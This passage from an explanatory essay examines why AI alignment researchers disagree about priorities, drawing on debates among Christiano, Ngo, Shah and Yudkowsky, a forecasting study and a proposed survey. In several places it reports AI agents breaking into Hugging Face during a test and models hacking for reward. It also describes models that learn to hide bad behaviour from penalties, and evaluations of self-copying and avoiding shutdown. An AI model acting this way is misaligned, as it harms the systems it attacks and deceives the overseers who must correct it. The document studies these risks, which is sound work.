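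It's also unclear whether MIRI's estimate rose before its strategy changed. The five MIRI employees in Bensinger's 2021 survey gave a median estimate of 70% for AI systems failing to do what their deployers intended. Herd's 99% is much higher, but it concerns MIRI's leaders and a different outcome. If the leaders' estimates were already close to 99% in 2021, a high P(doom) alone wouldn't explain when they changed strategy.

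Someone with a high P(doom) doesn't have to support a halt. Another person who replied to Herd pointed out that someone could expect doom and still believe government involvement would make it more likely. A person with a moderate estimate could also support intervention, because it would end the race between companies and lower the risk further.

People also disagree about what is politically possible. Herd sees almost no chance that humanity will give up strong AGI and suggests working hard on alignment while slowing development as much as possible. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that large political changes often seem impossible until shortly before they happen, because many people change their minds together once those they trust do. Early support for a pause would then not reliably predict how much support it could eventually get. Ngo agreed, but thought the debate over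 a pause was too narrow, since a rapidly changing world might allow policies that nobody has yet imagined.

A belief in short timelines can support either change of direction. It gives the DeepMind team a reason to favour work that produces results soon, but someone who shares the team's forecast could also follow MIRI's example. Another commenter on the team's post worried that people were taking short timelines as a reason to do whatever they could in the time left, and argued that they should try to get more time instead. The commenter wanted interpretability researchers to consider moving into activism and policy first, and to make safety work for short timelines their second priority.

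### Christiano's changes of role

Christiano's estimate of the chance of AI takeover has stayed roughly the same, at 22% in 2023 and about 20–30% in August 2026. In that period he advised the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and returned to theoretical research at ARC. In September 2026 he also joined the boards of OpenAI and its nonprofit, with a seat on the nonprofit's safety and security committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

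A change in his overall estimate therefore doesn't explain these moves well. He also doesn't seem to have been won over to a different research method each time. He continued to advise governments and AI developers after returning to ARC, and said he might do more of it later. He said he returned because existing methods might fail and there was no good alternative, which is the argument behind his calculation of ARC's value.

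His view of method did change. Rereading an essay he wrote about alignment in 2016, he decided that it had focused too much on inventing new methods and that he had underrated scientific understanding. Yet he chose to lead a project that is trying to invent a new method, even though he thinks such work should be only a small part of what the field does. What someone works on can depend on what others are neglecting, so it doesn't always show which kind of research they think most people should do.

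### Whether existing techniques can scale

In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano and the commenter who found him too optimistic about existing methods agree that recent models have behaved badly but disagree about what this implies. Christiano mentions an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and the commenter mentions hacks of several companies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test in July.

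Christiano had written that modern AI systems aren't aligned with what people intend, but also that existing methods had a 70–80% chance of lasting until AI is broadly superhuman. The commenter asked how methods could "scale" to superintelligence if they don't work now. Christiano replied that his standard for a breakdown was takeover, not misbehaviour, so a model that cheats or hacks doesn't yet meet it. He thinks a few lines of defence remain before current systems pose a significant risk of takeover, though he doesn't know how long they will last.

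This cleared up most of the commenter's confusion but left a disagreement. Christiano thinks developers could push serious alignment methods harder, and the commenter doubted that any such methods existed. The commenter also argued that the latest hacking incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates in all models, even though companies had invested very different amounts in alignment. If that is right, the extra investment did little to prevent this kind of failure.

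The comparison would be strong evidence if some companies had used the methods well and still had as many incidents, but weak evidence if all of them had used the methods badly, as Christiano's view suggests. Someone who starts with a 25% probability that existing methods can't scale should raise it to 50% if they think the incidents are three times as likely when the methods can't scale as when they can. They should stay at 25% if they think careless developers would have had the same incidents with adequate methods. The commenter gave the similar rates as an impression, without figures, so readers can't check how close they were.

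Christiano doesn't find the incidents reassuring. He thinks the past few years have made one failure look more likely, in which developers penalise bad behaviour and the model learns to avoid the penalty by hiding it. In his view, getting from a model that hacks a company for reward to a smarter one that tries to take over the US government requires nothing conceptually new. He also doubts that watching existing methods fail will teach researchers how to replace them. Nanda's team, by contrast, sees failures in current models as an opportunity to learn. Christiano can agree with the commenter that the failures are serious and with Nanda that current methods deserve more work, and still want an alternative that doesn't depend on learning from future failures.

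In reply to another reader, Christiano said that other approaches depend on developers finding details of training that affect how the model behaves in new situations and that can be changed without making it much less competitive. He expects ARC's methods would probably still work if there are no such details.

The commenter called the case for adjusting training "very weak" but didn't rule out success, and thought existing methods might scale if developers went much more slowly. The commenter gave no P(doom), so we can't tell whether the disagreement reflects different overall estimates of risk. Christiano said he was sure he was more optimistic than the commenter that adjusting training would help, but that the difference didn't seem worth arguing about there.

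## How such disagreements can be clarified

Ngo and Shah had to correct their ideas of each other's views before they could find out where they disagreed. Shah had inferred from Ngo's views on method that Ngo expected doom, and Ngo had written that people doing incremental work seemed to have "given up". Ngo later said he should have written something narrower, for example that they had given up on the most fundamental parts of the problem. He guessed that both mistakes came from writing quickly and with some frustration.

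### Which questions exposed the errors

Shah exposed Ngo's mistake by naming specific lines of research, such as AI control. Ngo then had to separate his doubts about engineering-style methods from his complaint about political work.

Shah's own mistake became clear when Ngo explained which claims he endorsed and then mentioned, without being asked, that his P(doom) was below 50%. Asking for the figure at the start would have been quicker than inferring it from Ngo's views on method.

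Shah also wrote down his own claim next to two guesses at Ngo's: that nobody can tell whether incremental work helps or harms, or that people should avoid work that could backfire. This is a good way to look for a crux, because the other person only has to choose an option or reject them all. But Ngo's next reply was mostly about whose position was more common among readers, and Shah later decided that this hadn't been his real objection.

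Ngo and Shah never settled what "reliably" meant in Ngo's claim that incremental approaches don't reliably improve things. Shah said he would agree with the claim on some readings, but on those readings he would say the same of almost anything interesting. Ngo thought they both doubted that any single project makes reliable progress, but disagreed about whether whole communities do.

A research community can be much more reliable than any of its individual projects. Suppose a community runs 100 projects of equal size, each with a 60% chance of lowering the risk slightly and a 40% chance of raising it by the same amount. No single project is reliable, but if the projects succeed or fail independently, there is about a 97% chance that more of them help than harm. If they all depend on one assumption, such as that a model's behaviour in tests reveals its motives, they help or harm together,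 and the community is no more reliable than one project.

Ngo's doubt about a whole community therefore makes most sense if he expects its projects to fail together. He and Shah could have asked each other how likely that is, and how much they expect the community's work to change the risk on average. Ngo never gave a figure to compare with Shah's minimum of 10% for the chance of harm.

*Why They Disagree*, a working paper on arguments about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast, classifies the premises of such arguments as definitional, factual, causal or moral. In these terms, Ngo and Shah had a definitional problem with "reliably" and a causal disagreement about the effects of incremental work. Agreeing on the definition would have let them argue about the causal question, though it would not have settled it.

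### The 2021 conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky

Ngo had taken part in a much longer and more organised debate with Yudkowsky in September 2021. After spending much of it questioning Yudkowsky's views, Ngo wrote up his own in a shared document. Yudkowsky and several others commented on individual passages, which made wrong guesses easy to catch.

For example, an exchange between Ngo and Yudkowsky narrowed the set of AI abilities they disagreed about. Ngo expected AI systems to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of scientific research while still being far from general intelligence, and he thought Yudkowsky disagreed. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, before the world ends. He did not extend this to an AI that could design nanomachines, which he considered a different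 order of problem and one that could decisively change the world's situation.

Ngo also thought that Yudkowsky was extrapolating from the large gap in ability between chimpanzees and humans without a detailed account of what caused it. Ngo attributed the gap to humans' bigger brains, their adaptations for learning from each other, and the rich culture they can learn from. AI systems learn from human culture from the beginning, so he didn't expect them to make the same sudden jump. Yudkowsky answered that he did have a more detailed picture, but wouldn't publish a correct list of what current systems lacked because it could help people build AGI. Ngo apologised for the wrong inference and asked how they could continue without spreading dangerous information. He had learned that Yudkowsky had unstated reasons, but he couldn't assess them.

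Ngo and Yudkowsky made some progress on politics by using a common scale. Ngo listed past efforts in rough order of how much competent power they took, from banning chemical and biological weapons, through the Apollo programme, to the Second World War. He guessed that stopping any other country from leading in AI would take the US and China about as much effort as the weapons ban. Yudkowsky thought it would take something closer to the First World War, including credible military threats against former allies. He added that an effort on the scale of the Second World War would start to buy significant time, but that nobody would come close to making it.

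Both men could see from this how far apart their views were, which they could not have learned from the statement "governance is hard". The scale couldn't show who was right, and Ngo called his own placements wild speculation. Despite the debate, Shah misjudged Ngo's P(doom) four years later.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's study

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes one that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 participants in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics: nine "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) and two experts in relevant fields. The other eleven were concerned about AI and included safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well.

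Participants read, debated online and held video calls with members of the other group, in which they summarised each other's views. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

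| | Median before | Median after | Range before | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0000001%–3% | 0.0001%–2% |
| Concerned participants | 25% | 20% | 4%–65% | 2.4%–55% |

Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the debate probably wasn't the main reason. Three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that wouldn't meet the study's definition, so their estimate fell even though they may have been just as worried as before.

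Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that, in a survey at the end of the project, each group described the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. However, one reader noticed that the sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive.

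The participants and organisers also proposed about 250 possible cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030, and collected forecasts on the most promising. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its value with a typical pair of participants.

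| | Sceptic's risk estimate | Concerned participant's risk estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before anyone knows | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.2% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.2% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The sceptic thought there was a 15% chance of such a finding and the concerned participant 31.5%, which Rosenberg and colleagues combined into about 22%. If we weight the two possible gaps by this combined probability, the expected gap is just under 22 points, about 5% smaller than at the start. This pair would disagree more if evaluators found the abilities. The gap is expected to shrink because evaluators are more likely to find nothing, which would make the concerned participant less worried.

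The best crux closed so little of the gap partly because of arithmetic. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Alignment researchers who put the risk at 20% and 60% have more room to move towards each other.

Timing explained more of the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to surpass people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about risk over the next thousand years, and included outcomes such as a halving of the population, the sceptics' median was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. But the sceptics expected AI to displace people as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the concerned group expected this in 2045. People who disagree that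 much about timing might want different research even if they agree about the eventual danger.

The groups also trusted different evidence. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 there would be a theoretical solution to alignment accepted by most people who had thought carefully about it. Such a solution would lower the concerned group's median estimate from 25% to 2% but wouldn't change the median sceptic's. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the concerned group gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A reader suggested that this might not be a general preference, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory of why the future will be different, while a sceptic can point to the past.

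For each group, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group's question was about Christiano, Nanda, Ngo, Shah and Nate Soares of MIRI. If at least three of them said their P(doom) had halved, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall to 6%, while the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason is that participants would see a change of mind among people they trust as a sign of important new evidence, though it could also be conformity.

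These results are about the size of the risk, and the organisers chose the participants because they disagreed about it. To apply the method to research priorities, the organisers could recruit alignment researchers with similar risk estimates but opposing agendas, and ask them what result by 2030 would most change which research they favour. Ngo and Shah might pick a result showing whether simple repairs to alignment tests, like Anthropic's, still work on much more capable models.

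### Examining the foundations of each agenda

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum proposed that alignment researchers deliberately examine the assumptions behind each agenda. In most sciences, researchers don't have to do this separately, because rival theories eventually predict different experimental results and the weaker ones lose support. But alignment agendas may differ only in what they predict about systems that don't exist yet, so a researcher can spend years making progress within an agenda without learning whether it would work.

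The contributor wants researchers to agree on whether an agenda would help to align AGI if it succeeded. They could agree on this and still disagree about which agenda is most likely to succeed. For example, someone who wants to use interpretability to catch deceptive models would have to explain why it should work on an AGI that is trying to hide its deception.

Critics could then test the assumptions. The contributor's example is Stuart Armstrong's work on value learning, in which an AI system tries to infer what people value from how they act. Armstrong argued that the same behaviour can fit any values, depending on what we assume about how people make mistakes. This challenged the foundation of a research agenda without waiting for an AGI.

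Few assumptions are open to such a general argument. Stating that an agenda depends on existing methods scaling shows what its supporters must believe, but not how likely those methods are to scale. Researchers still need to estimate that probability, and for most of them it won't be the same as their P(doom).

### Nielsen's objection to P(doom)

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, takes the risk seriously but calls the idea of a "probability of doom" badly misleading, because the outcome depends on choices people can still make. Some of these choices would make doom nearly inevitable and others extremely unlikely. He became frustrated when he heard people at AI companies quote their figures as if their own decisions made no difference. He thinks the term works mainly as marketing, because a forceful number from a respected person makes others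 pay attention.

One answer is that we routinely estimate the probability of things we can influence. A reader of Nielsen's essay compared estimating P(doom) to asking whether a country will win a war, which depends heavily on what its people do. People who learn that they will probably lose may do something drastic, while those who expect to win may carry on as before.

Another reader showed how an estimate can include human choices by giving a 7% chance that anyone would be alive in 100 years, but a 98% chance if MIRI controlled all AI research or if the research somehow stopped. The 7% sounds fatalistic by itself, but the two figures together imply that human decisions matter enormously.

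Nielsen's objection is therefore strong against a single unconditional estimate, but much weaker against a set of conditional ones. It also fits the exchange between Ngo and Shah. When Shah learned that Ngo's P(doom) was below 50%, he dropped a wrong assumption but still didn't know why Ngo distrusted incremental work. A commenter who shared Nielsen's dislike of the term suggested asking instead whether dangerous AGI will arrive soon and whether alignment is hard. Those questions reveal more about a person's reasons, but two researchers can easily agree on both answers and still prioritize different work.

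### A survey that could separate the explanations

None of these procedures measures how common each kind of disagreement is. A survey could, if the same alignment researchers answered questions about their priorities and about everything that might explain them. With about 200 respondents, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.2. Each question would need to specify an event, a date and a set of conditions, because wording alone can change a risk estimate by tens of percentage points.

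| Subject | Question |
|---|---|
| Overall risk | How likely is AI to cause extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100, given the effort you expect people to make? |
| Existing methods | How likely are existing alignment methods, if developers apply them well, to prevent a takeover until AI is broadly superhuman? |
| Threat model | Which threat is likeliest to cause the catastrophe, and how would you divide your overall risk among the threats listed? |
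| Effect of added work | If 100 more people worked on this agenda for five years, by how many percentage points would the risk change, and how likely would they be to increase it? |
| Trust in theory and experiment | In these cases from other fields, how far would you rely on a careful argument, and how far on an experiment with a simplified system? |
| Priorities | How would you divide 100 additional researchers, equally able in every area, among the agendas listed? |

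The question about added work has to allow for the possibility that the work does harm. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much alignment work, though well intentioned, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities, and Ngo has similar worries. Asking separately about the average effect and the chance of harm would also help show which one a person has in mind when they call an agenda unreliable.

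The cases used to measure trust should be unrelated to AI. If researchers asked respondents directly whether they trust theory, someone who works on agent foundations would probably say yes because of their job, and the answer would only reflect their choice of agenda. The question about 100 researchers should specify how many people already work in each area, since someone might value an agenda highly but think it has enough staff.

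To compare two allocations, we can count how many of the 100 researchers would have to move to turn one into the other. Suppose two randomly chosen respondents differ by 50 researchers on average. If pairs with nearly equal risk estimates still differ by 47, while pairs who trust theory to the same degree differ by only 20, then respondents' trust in theory predicts their priorities much better than their overall risk estimates do. We should also measure pairs who share a high estimate separately from pairs who share a low one, because one group may disagree about priorities more than the other.

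| Explanation | Answers that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Risk estimates | People with similar overall risk choose similar allocations, even if they trust different methods |
| Research methods | People with similar trust in theory and experiment choose similar allocations, even if their risk estimates are far apart |
| Threat models | People who divide the risk in similar ways choose similar allocations, whatever the total |
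| Habits of mind and institutions | Training, employer or trust in abstract argument predicts both risk estimates and allocations, and little connection between the two remains among people who are alike in these respects |

Allocations might instead correlate with answers about whether existing methods can scale. This would suggest that researchers mainly disagree about how hard alignment is. We would then want to know whether they based that judgement on theory or experiments.

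Allocations should closely match the answers about added work, because most people put researchers where they expect them to do the most good. A close match would not show that these answers explain the disagreement, because a researcher's method may determine how much they expect from each agenda. If it does, comparing only people who give the same answers would hide the influence of method.

### Why correlation would not be enough

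Three researchers could all put the risk at 60%, trust theory, and give agent foundations 50 of the 100 places, but for different reasons. One might have become convinced that AI was dangerous and then looked for research that could still help. Another might have trained as a mathematician, found most experiments on current models unconvincing, and raised their risk estimate because they thought the field was making no progress. The third might have joined a group whose members already thought the risk was high and trusted theory. The risk estimate influenced the choice of method in the first case, the view of methods influenced the risk estimate in the second, and the group influenced both in the third.

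Repeating the survey every year would help, because it would show whether people's risk estimates or their preferred research changed first. But the first change might not have caused the second. A serious accident, for example, could raise people's risk estimates immediately and change their preferred research a year later, when they had found new jobs.

Researchers could also ask respondents to imagine a different level of risk and divide the 100 places again. The researchers would have to specify why the risk had changed. If Shah learned only that P(doom) was 80%, he might conclude that incremental work was less useful than he had thought. He would have less reason to change his mind about how well the techniques work if he learned that the figure was 80% because governments had abandoned safety rules. A version in which only the politics changes would therefore better test whether the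 size of the risk affects his choice. But people may misjudge what they would do if they really believed the new figure.

An experiment would provide the strongest evidence. The organisers could randomly assign half the respondents to spend several days examining new results on whether existing methods can scale, and give the other half material on an unrelated subject. If the first group changed its allocations, the organisers would know this evidence had caused the change. They would still have to find out how, since the results might change respondents' confidence in experiments as well as their estimates of the risk. They also couldn't assume that similar evidence had caused the original disagreement.
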